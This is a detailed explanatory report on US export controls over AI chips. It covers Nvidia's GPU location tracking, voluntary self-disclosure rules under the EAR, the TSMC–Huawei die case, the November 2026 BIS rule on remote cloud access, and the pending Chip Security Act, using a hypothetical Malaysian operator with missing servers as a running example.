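Fleet Intelligence uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to estimate where they are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away a server can be. If a chip responds to a computer in Johor within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen.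 A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

In the Johor example, the tool should show that 12 servers had stopped responding, if the operator had installed it on them. It would not show whether they were in China, in a repair shop or switched off. It would also miss forbidden rental, because the chips would be where they should be. Nvidia says BIS can use the data in audits, but that is different from BIS receiving an automatic report when a server disappears. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties operators will face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Still, the tool would give BIS something to compare with an operator's account. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps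 infeasible, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, and Nvidia's decision to require the tool weakens that argument.

Nvidia also announced three senior positions: a chief compliance officer to oversee export controls and other trade rules, a chief security officer, and a vice president to lead a new team on intelligence and national security. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that all three would report directly to Huang. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* adds that the compliance officer will also report to the board. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

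An officer who reports to the chief executive can get a shipment stopped quickly and is harder for sales managers to ignore. But the arrangement fails when the concern is about the chief executive himself or a customer he wants to protect. The security officer and the vice president are not independent enough for such a case if Huang is their only superior.

The compliance officer might be a safe person to report to, depending on whether she can meet the directors without Huang, whether he can dismiss her or cut her budget, and whether she can hold a shipment over his objection. Nvidia's public commitments don't settle these points. Access to the board is no guarantee either. Super Micro's Liaw was a board member, and Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following an intervention by President Trump. It would be safer to send a report to a committee of directors with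 no stake in the disputed sales.

These officers also work for Nvidia, so they can do little for a technician at a cloud operator in Johor. Huang's written statement to the Senate mentions the new posts, the board committee and Fleet Intelligence, but no channel for a customer's employees to report missing chips.

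## Voluntary disclosure under US export law, and the TSMC case

Nvidia and Megaspeed's employees had no general duty under the EAR to tell BIS about a suspected diversion. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations and penalties, anyone who learns that a violation has occurred or may occur "may" notify the Office of Export Enforcement, BIS's investigative arm. The same passage states that this is not one of the reporting requirements a company can be punished for ignoring. A company that keeps quiet about its own violation does not commit a second one, unless another rule required it to report.

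Some other rules do push companies towards BIS, and in certain situations they amount to a duty.

### Rules that push a company towards BIS

General Prohibition Ten (also § 764.2(e) of the EAR), mentioned in the Super Micro case, bans companies from dealing with goods they know to be involved in a violation. It covers storing and using the goods, and it applies to companies outside the United States. If an AI cloud operator learns that some of its servers reached it through an illegal export, it has to stop using them, and even keeping them in the building is a problem.

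The operator needs BIS's permission to use the items again, and its request must describe the violation, the items and everyone involved. A company that did nothing wrong can also ask for permission, and BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* says the agency won't treat such a request as a confession if the company doesn't want it to. Permission covers only future dealings and doesn't erase liability for past ones. Returning an illegally exported server to the United States requires only a notice.

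So an operator that still has the servers must choose between telling BIS and losing the use of expensive machines. The ban gives the operator much less reason to report servers that have vanished, because it has already lost the use of them.

BIS once required companies to report on goods that somebody else may have exported illegally. After the comprehensive US embargo on Libya ended in April 2004, companies wanted to service equipment there that might have arrived unlawfully. BIS let them work on the less sensitive items without a licence, but within 90 days of first working on an item, they had to report everything material they knew about how it had reached Libya. This part of the EAR contains no equivalent duty for AI chips.

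The ban on false statements may be more useful when servers go missing. It covers lying to BIS directly or through someone else, and it treats every statement as continuing in effect. Anyone who has made a statement must notify BIS in writing, immediately, on receiving information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact has changed. Suppose an operator certified to its supplier that the servers would stay in a particular building, and the supplier relied on this when exporting them. If the servers disappear, the operator arguably has to correct its statement, though it is unclear whether the duty to update extends to a certificate that only the supplier saw. The duty does not apply to an operator that never certified anything.

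Companies must also keep records of export transactions, generally for five years, and produce them when BIS asks. Keeping records doesn't by itself bring a violation to anyone's attention, but it makes it harder for a company to give a false account later.

BIS can also attach reporting conditions to an individual licence, and breaking one is a violation. A licence holder might therefore have to report a missing server within days, while another operator that bought the same model without needing a licence could stay silent. The November 2026 rule on remote access brings more data centres under licences, so such conditions could become more common.

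### How a company discloses its own violation

A company that voluntarily discloses a violation follows § 764.5 of the EAR. BIS distinguishes minor or technical violations, such as a harmless error in a customs filing, from significant ones, which involve an aggravating factor such as recklessness or harm to national security. A short account is enough for minor violations. A company can combine a quarter's worth of them into one submission, and BIS will generally close the matter within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. Sending AI servers to China without a licence would almost certainly count as a significant violation.

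For a significant violation, the company should send an initial notification as soon as possible after discovering it. The notification can be brief, giving the company's name, a contact person, and the general nature and extent of the suspected violation. If there is still time to stop a shipment from reaching an unauthorized recipient, the company should contact BIS promptly rather than wait until it can send a written notification.

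The company then investigates itself. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of export transactions, and a company that reviews a shorter period gets no credit for violations it misses. The full account is due 180 days after BIS receives the initial notification. It must explain what happened and how, identify every person and organisation involved, list the items with their quantities and values, and include supporting documents. A company official certifies that the account is true, and a false statement in it would be a new violation.

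BIS can extend the deadline, but it may ask for something in return, such as an agreement to pause the statute of limitations. Missing the deadline is not a violation, but the company may lose some or all of its credit. If the company meets the deadline, the entire disclosure, including violations discovered only during the company's review, counts as made on the day of the initial notification. This encourages companies to notify BIS before they know everything.

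A voluntary self-disclosure must have the full knowledge and authorisation of senior management, so an employee who writes to BIS on her own isn't making one for her employer. The company also gets no credit if the government has already learned substantially the same thing from another source and begun an inquiry, so it can lose its credit if BIS acts on an employee's report first. A sensible company that knows this will take her internal report seriously and disclose quickly, but a less sensible one will try to keep her quiet.

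BIS investigates after receiving a disclosure of a significant violation. It can then close the case, send a warning letter, seek a settlement, bring charges, or refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution.

### What disclosure does to the penalty

Under BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, the starting point for a fine in a settlement depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The legal maximum per violation is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum ($364,992 in 2024), whichever is greater.

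Twelve H100 servers at about $280,000 each, the price used above for OBON's purchases, would be worth some $3.4 million. The starting points for diverting them would be:

| | Company disclosed it | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $1.7 million | Up to the transaction value: $3.4 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $3.4 million | Up to the legal maximum: $6.7 million |

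BIS then adjusts the figure up or down for the circumstances, but never above the legal maximum. Disclosure halves the ceiling, but a disclosed egregious case has the same ceiling as an undisclosed ordinary one, so a company's lawyers will care almost as much about how BIS classifies the case as about disclosure. A foreign operator may worry less about the fine than about BIS's power to deny a company access to all goods covered by the EAR, which would leave an AI cloud operator unable to buy or repair most of its chips.

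BIS also counts a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor, a policy it adopted in 2023 and wrote into its penalty guidance in September 2024. The factor applies only when a firm "uncovers a significant apparent violation" of its own and then chooses not to disclose it, so it doesn't cover a firm that never counted its servers and so never found any missing. BIS can still treat that firm as reckless, or as having had reason to know, and it considers whether the company arranged its business so that managers would not find out. But proving this takes much more work than producing an internal memo about missing servers.

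### Credit for reporting someone else

If a company has given the government tips that led to enforcement against another party, BIS may also count this as exceptional cooperation in a later case against the company itself. For example, a server maker whose 2024 report of a suspicious customer led to enforcement could ask for leniency over an unrelated mistake in 2026.

This gives companies like Nvidia and Super Micro a weak reason to report a suspicion even though they don't have to. The credit helps a company only if it gets into trouble, and BIS decides how much it counts, while the cost of losing a large customer is immediate.

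### The Justice Department's parallel policy

BIS handles civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. On 10 March 2026 the department replaced its offices' separate policies with a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Its National Security Division confirmed on 30 March that the policy covers export controls.

Under the new policy, prosecutors will generally decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as serious harm or a recent earlier offence. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, the division's previous policy presumed a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which prosecutors don't charge the company as long as it keeps its promises. A company with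 aggravating circumstances can now still get such an agreement if it discloses, cooperates and fixes the problem, with a fine at least 50 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range.

A company that follows BIS's procedure in full but doesn't also disclose to the Justice Department could lose the more valuable of the two benefits. Disclosures made only to a regulator generally don't qualify under the department's policy, though prosecutors may take them into account, according to KPMG's *DOJ Extends Corporate Enforcement Policy Department-Wide*. Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) therefore advises companies facing possible criminal liability to consider disclosing to the National Security Division as well as the regulator.

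The previous policy had already helped at least one organisation, the research contractor USRA. Its employee Jonathan Soong pleaded guilty in January 2023 to export violations in a scheme to get sensitive aeronautics software to a Chinese university. The Justice Department did not charge USRA, according to Mondaq's *Voluntary Disclosure of Export Control Violations Is Critical for Settling Criminal Liability*. Disclosure is relatively easy when an organisation can present itself as the victim of a dishonest employee, but much harder when the person who would have to authorise it took part in the scheme, as a board member allegedly did at Super Micro.

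### What BIS asks of data centres

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, is mainly for companies that sell AI chips. It also affects data centres, because BIS wants sellers to question them before delivery.

A seller should get a written attestation from the data centre that the supposed user is allowed to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure to run the servers. Ideally the seller also visits the site or sends an independent auditor. A cloud operator should attest that it isn't letting companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, use the chips to train AI models. It should also promise to comply with the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its customers. Refusing to answer may itself be a red flag.

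BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, 10 megawatts can power about 1,000 servers holding 8,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling. Smaller sites get less attention, although a dozen servers can disappear from them just as easily.

The attestation about Chinese customers went further than the law in 2025. The law generally restricted such rentals only if the operator knew, for example, that the model being trained would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An operator with a lawful Chinese customer might therefore have been unable to sign honestly. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for acting against US security interests even if they had broken no rule.

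BIS did not ask anyone to report to it or ask operators to count their servers after delivery. But if an operator lies in a signed attestation and a seller relies on it to export chips, the lie may violate the ban on false statements. If the facts change later, the duty to correct earlier statements may apply. BIS also told companies not to "self-blind", meaning that they should not avoid information to escape a licence requirement.

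### A chip that somebody else found

The TSMC case shows how late a report can come when a company has no way, or no strong reason, to discover a diversion itself. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to study their components, found silicon made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said it had not supplied Huawei since US restrictions cut off sales in September 2020.

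TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing it. TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese authorities and stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the silicon in the Huawei product. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

By then it was too late to get the chips back. Gregory Allen, who also told Congress about the copied serial numbers, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the total at nearly 3 million. Neither figure is a count published by TSMC.

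Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Since the maximum is normally twice the value of the transactions, a fine of that size would imply sales of at least about $500 million. The report described a possible penalty, not a decision by BIS.

As TSMC has argued, a contract chipmaker can see little of what happens to its products after delivery, but TSMC could see the chip's design. Heim thought TSMC should not have made such a chip for a company headquartered in China, given the risk that it would end up with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put more of the burden on chipmakers, which must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless, for instance, an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it isn't.

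TSMC went to the authorities once TechInsights had shown it the evidence, so it would be unfair to say that it hid what it knew. Under BIS's rules, a disclosure prompted by an outsider can still qualify unless the government has already received the same information and opened an inquiry. The Justice Department's 2026 policy is stricter and excludes disclosures made under an imminent threat of exposure. A company that discloses a violation because a laboratory is about to publish its findings might therefore get credit from BIS but not from prosecutors.

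Outsiders were able to uncover this case because Huawei sold a product that a laboratory could obtain and open. A diverted Nvidia server in a locked data centre in China is much harder to obtain. If a researcher did get one, she could not identify the operator that lost it just by knowing that Nvidia made the chip. She would need the serial number, and smugglers know how to remove labels. Journalists found the Blackwell servers in Shanghai, but the customer they came from was not publicly identified as a result.

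### Does disclosure work because it is voluntary?

Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that it gives BIS better information than a duty to report would, because a company that reports only because it must can do the minimum. A company that expects something in return has reason to hand over names, documents and five years of history, including evidence against others.

Making reports compulsory could also reduce the credit companies get for voluntary disclosure. The Justice Department's definition of voluntary disclosure, quoted in the National Law Review, excludes anything the company already had an obligation to disclose to the Department. A duty to report to BIS would not literally trigger that exclusion, but the EAR's rules on foreign boycotts set a more worrying precedent. Under those rules, a mandatory report that reveals a violation counts as information from another source,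 so the company can no longer get voluntary disclosure credit for it. BIS has no such provision for chip diversion. If Congress creates a duty to report missing chips, as bills pending in December 2026 would, it should specify whether companies can still get credit for those reports.

The opposing argument is that the present system rewards companies for not looking for violations, because a company that never counts its servers never has to choose between disclosing a violation and risking a heavier penalty for staying silent.

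Even a company that investigates may have little financial reason to disclose what it finds. If disclosure halves the fine, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one half. Epoch AI's central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. At that rate, in the egregious version of the 12-server example, the expected fine for a company that stays silent would be at most $1.7 million, while a company that discloses could be fined up to $3.4 million. This simple calculation leaves out prison, the loss of access to American chips and the possibility that BIS closes the case without a fine. All three favour disclosure, and for an executive who might go to prison they probably outweigh the fine. The calculation also leaves out the costs of the internal investigation and of losing a customer, which favour silence.

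On balance, the objection seems right about AI cloud operators. Voluntary disclosure works reasonably well for a company that already has good controls and discovers that an employee has deceived it. It does little about an operator that doesn't check, because BIS can punish deliberate blindness only after somebody else has given it a reason to investigate. Requiring regular inventories while keeping the credit for full and early disclosure would address this better than abolishing the credit, because the inventories would supply the knowledge that most existing rules depend on.

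In the Johor example, the operator has no licence conditions and no general duty to report the 12 missing servers to BIS. If it certified to its supplier where the servers would be, it may have to correct that statement immediately. General Prohibition Ten has little bearing on the missing machines, but the operator should stop using the three relabelled ones if the evidence makes it highly probable that they are illegally exported substitutes. It could also send BIS an initial notification now, since § 764.5 covers companies that believe they "may have violated" the rules, and use the next 180 days to find out whether the servers are in China or at the repair shop. The manager who told the technician to drop the matter has made the company's position worse, because BIS considers what supervisors knew. If senior management then learns that the servers went to China with the company's involvement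 and still decides not to file, that decision becomes an aggravating factor. The technician may report to BIS herself, but her report would not count as the company's disclosure and could end the company's chance of making one.

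## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The disclosure rules matter once somebody has discovered a violation. Since 19 November 2026, another rule has required chip sellers and AI cloud operators to find out who is using the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, while the public could still comment and BIS could still change it.

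The limit on remote access is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A change to § 742.6 requires a licence for most deliveries of AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them afterwards. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, but the chips are still those under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

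The licence requirement in § 744.24 applies when a data centre gives companies from a restricted country access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

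National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, slightly above the rounded figure of 15,800 used so far. At that figure, the 800 chips rented out in the Johor example are still above the threshold, but 700 would be below it:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400

The 758th chip crosses the line, so the operator could avoid the licence requirement by renting this customer 43 fewer chips. Newer hardware reaches the threshold much sooner, by the same article's estimates:

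| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 (95 servers of eight) |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt, at roughly 10 kilowatts each. In 2025, BIS had recommended extra scrutiny at ten times that size. WilmerHale called the threshold notably low. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide licence requirement BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

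The calculation covers only the part of a data centre that companies from restricted countries can use, whatever the centre's total size. The Johor operator's other 1,200 chips are excluded as long as its other customers have no connection to those countries. Two Chinese customers with 400 chips each would apparently count the same as one with 800.

The rule requires no licence if the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. This exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese video platform could therefore rent thousands of chips in Johor to rank clips, but would lose the exemption if it also ran a chatbot on them.

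### Linked data centres and customers' customers

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between the sites is enough. If the Johor operator moved 100 of the 800 rented chips to a second site and ran the two sites together, the total would still be 12.67 million.

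But the count is per data centre or group of linked data centres, not per customer. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence under § 744.24. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

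The rule also covers indirect access. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains or supplies models for an end user in a restricted one. If a Singaporean startup rents another 100 chips in Johor to train a model for a client in Beijing, those chips count, even though the operator's contract names only the startup. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

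The customer checks go further than the licence requirement. They should also establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, even if neither the customer nor its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

BIS enforces these checks mainly through the sellers of chips. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre above the threshold. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to produce it. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead.

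An operator that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to answer. If the rule had applied when Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed had refused to provide customer records, Nvidia would have had to either resolve the doubt or treat the sale as needing a licence. The presumption puts much less pressure on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

### Chips that are already installed

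Section 744.24 also applies after delivery. The EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", so a server can be transferred without being moved. If a data centre starts to provide more than the threshold amount to companies from restricted countries, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

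An operator that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company would need a licence before giving it another 100. An operator might also need a licence, even without a new contract, if a Chinese group bought an existing customer, because the customer's ultimate parent would then be in China. A check made only when the customer signs up would miss such a change in ownership. The rule does not cover chips in data centres in the United States, because they have not been exported.

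If an operator was already providing "significant" computing power to companies from restricted countries before the rule was published, it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against operators that continue without a licence.

WilmerHale pointed out that the rule neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition that these licences would lift. A&O Shearman considered it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP is significant. If the rental in the Johor example began before 19 November 2026, the operator should assume that it must get a licence by February or reduce the rental. If the rental began later, the operator needed a licence before starting it.

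BIS also claims some older arrangements were already illegal. Since 2023, § 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China. According to BIS, this requirement covers chips for a data centre in which such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS says companies that broke the requirement "should" make a voluntary self-disclosure.

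Many companies had understood the law differently because of BIS's earlier advice on rentals. The National Law Review article criticises the new reading as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right and Alibaba was using more than half of a data centre, supplying chips to Megaspeed for Alibaba's use might have required a licence in 2025. The Johor customer rents 800 of 2,000 chips, or 40 percent, which is below this older limit.

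BIS wants operators to apply for licences for their existing rentals, but an application for a site where a Chinese customer uses most of the chips could reveal a past violation to BIS. Before the operator applies, it and its supplier would have to decide whether to disclose any such violation.

### Deliveries to Malaysia and four other countries

The second part of the rule covers the countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Since 19 November, this part has required a licence to export or reexport advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country works with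 it on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS has threatened measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

Because of this, the Johor operator would need a licence to replace the 12 missing servers, although it bought the originals without one. BIS could then ask what had happened to the originals. The date of the disappearance also matters, because selling the servers to another Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would generally have needed no US licence before 19 November but would normally need one now.

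The five-country requirement has an exception for recipients whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters are in the United States. The exception applies only if BIS receives monthly reports, and law firms disagree about who must file them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the recipient. WilmerHale puts it on the supplier, A&O Shearman on the exporter, and Morrison Foerster on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. BIS's summary of the rule lists the reports as a condition of the exception but doesn't specify who files them.

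The reading that the shipping party files is more plausible, because the report describes a transaction. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number, ECCN and TPP
- the quantity and the date of the transaction

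The report is due by the first business day of the following month. A seller would have all of this information in its order records. The two readings overlap in practice, since an American cloud company that ships its own servers to Malaysia is both exporter and recipient.

BIS learns from these reports how many chips arrived, but serial numbers aren't among the listed contents, and nobody has to report later on whether the chips are still there. BIS could compare the deliveries with a data centre's capacity, as officials did with Megaspeed's imports, but it would still need an inspection or an informant to find out that 12 servers had left a large site.

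### Duties to inform, and the missing servers

The rule creates several duties to pass on information, mostly about customers and deliveries.

| Who must act | What they must provide | Who receives it | Would it reveal a missing server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party shipping chips without a licence | Notice that a later change to restricted rental needs BIS authorization and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance | The recipient | No |
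| Seller, with the data centre's help | Records of the data centre's customer checks | BIS, if it asks | Unlikely, since the records concern customers |
| Owner or operator | Licence application for a change of use or an existing rental | BIS | Only if BIS asks about inventory |
| Party relying on the recommender exemption | A filing about the arrangement | BIS | No |
| Party shipping to a US-headquartered recipient in the five countries (on the likelier reading) | Monthly report of transactions | BIS | Only if BIS later counts the servers |

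Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places the duty to notify recipients in § 744.24(e). The notice has some value as evidence, because an operator that has received one will find it hard to claim that it did not know a Chinese customer's growing rental could require a licence.

The rule appears to contain no duty to report missing or altered chips. BIS's summary of the rule mentions none, and neither A&O Shearman's nor the National Law Review's account of the reporting requirements lists one. None of the three mentions whistleblowers. The Johor operator could truthfully answer every question about its customers without disclosing the empty racks or the altered labels.

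Losing servers can take an operator below the threshold. If the 12 missing servers were among those rented to the customer with the Chinese parent, that customer's access fell from 800 chips to 704, or about 11.1 million TPP. The operator would then no longer exceed the limit for remote access, although 96 chips might be in China. The diversion would still be illegal, because the controls on physically exporting chips there have no comparable minimum quantity, but the rule doesn't require the operator to report it to anyone.

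The rule does give some employees something more definite to report. A sales manager who knows that a Chinese company rents 800 H100s, and that the operator has no licence, can compare the contract with a number in the regulation. She doesn't have to prove that a chip moved. The rule helps the technician who found the empty racks much less, because she still can't show where the servers went. BIS could help her by making operators report losses as a condition of the licences they now need. But it would have to add the condition to each licence individually, and an operator that stayed below the threshold and bought no more chips would escape it.

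### The abandoned programme for trusted data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier tried to supervise foreign data centres by approving them in advance. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let approved operators receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each delivery. In exchange, the operators accepted conditions that BIS could not have imposed on an ordinary buyer.

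In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into universal and national authorizations. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the universal authorization would have let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world, while the national one would have covered specified locations up to a specified size. Both came with reporting requirements. Companies with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

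One reporting condition required a company with universal status to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under its authorization, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026. The company also had to give notice of planned data centres in countries it had not previously mentioned. BIS could respond by adding conditions or requiring a licence.

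This condition covered planned moves, so it would not have covered a theft or an unexplained gap in the inventory. But a company can't promise 60 days' notice of every cross-border move unless it keeps track of its chips. The November 2026 rule removed the data centre programme, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, although the general Validated End-User programme remains. Operators that need a licence may face similar conditions again, but the rule doesn't require all operators to keep BIS informed of where their chips are.

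### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the control on remote access a "logical extension" of the existing rules. A company headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, and BIS saw little reason to let it rent the same chips there without one. BIS fears that models trained on these chips could be used to help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and spy on other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping a server to China.

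The comparison is strong for training, because a Chinese company can copy a finished model home over the internet and no longer needs the chips in Johor. It is weaker for running models, because the customer loses the service as soon as the operator cuts off access, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working. A licence can therefore allow the rental on terms that BIS can later withdraw.

WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend ECRA to remote access through cloud services but has not become law. That support suggests BIS thought it needed new authority. BIS can reply that § 744.24 requires a licence for transferring a chip, not for selling a service. That reply is convincing for new deliveries, where the seller is plainly exporting something, but seems less so for an operator that bought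 its chips lawfully before the rule existed and has not moved them since.

US agencies may have disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of such a disagreement.

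Other objections are practical. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. Operators also need to know which existing rentals qualify for the 90 days, and how far down a chain of customers they have to look. These complaints have merit, because an operator has to decide by February, on the basis of an undefined word, whether to interrupt a large contract. Clearer definitions would also help employees tell a violation from a lawful rental.

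BIS is accepting comments for 60 days from publication. Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as 19 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig gives it as 18 January, which is the sixtieth day but also a federal holiday. Filing a comment doesn't suspend the rule or pause the 90-day period for existing rentals. BIS could add a duty to report missing or altered chips in the final version. It has imposed reporting duties by regulation before, including for equipment in Libya, so it might not have to wait for Congress.

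## The Chip Security Act and its duty to report diversion and tampering

The Chip Security Act, pending in Congress in December 2026, comes closest to creating the duty that BIS left out of its November rule. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Under the Act, exported AI chips would need a chip security mechanism, a technical or physical way to verify that they have not been diverted, such as a location check or an on-site inventory. The Act would also require reports to BIS when chips appear to have been diverted. The sponsors have changed this reporting requirement considerably since 2025, including who would have to report and what would trigger a report.

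As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Eastland reported that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. People familiar with the talks said the Act had undergone "minimal changes", but the negotiators had not yet released the final text.

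### The duty in the 2025 versions

The original bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to impose both parts. Anyone who had received a US licence or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip would have to "promptly report" to the head of BIS on obtaining "credible information" that:

- the chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application
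- it had gone to a user other than the one in the application
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or misleading a location check

The bill does not define "credible information", but the standard seems lower than knowledge under the EAR, which requires at least awareness of a high probability. A technician's account of an empty rack is credible even if the server is more likely to be at a repair shop than in China. The company would not need to know where the server went, because credible information that it is not at the address in the application would be enough.

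The duty applies only to information the licence holder "obtains", and the reporting clause doesn't require anyone to look for it. The required location checks were meant to produce some of that information, but a company could still avoid learning more, as it can under the present rules. "Promptly" is also vague. A company that reports within two days and one that reports after a three-month internal review could both claim to have complied.

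Two later drafts kept this duty but changed the provisions around it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July rewrite of the whole bill, extended the 180 days to a year and allowed on-site inventories and companies' own certifications to count as security mechanisms. In August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) proposed adding the Act to that year's defence bill. This was a discussion draft and was unfinished in places. A drafter had left the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" next to the clause letting Commerce keep a record of chips.

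The change in what counts as a security mechanism affects whether false server labels must be reported. Under the original bill, putting a false label on a server that still answered its location check might not have counted as tampering, because the examples of tampering all concerned security mechanisms. Once an inventory counts as a security mechanism, a false label puts false information into that mechanism, so the duty to report applies. Both drafts also added "falsify" to the list of examples.

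### What changed in 2026

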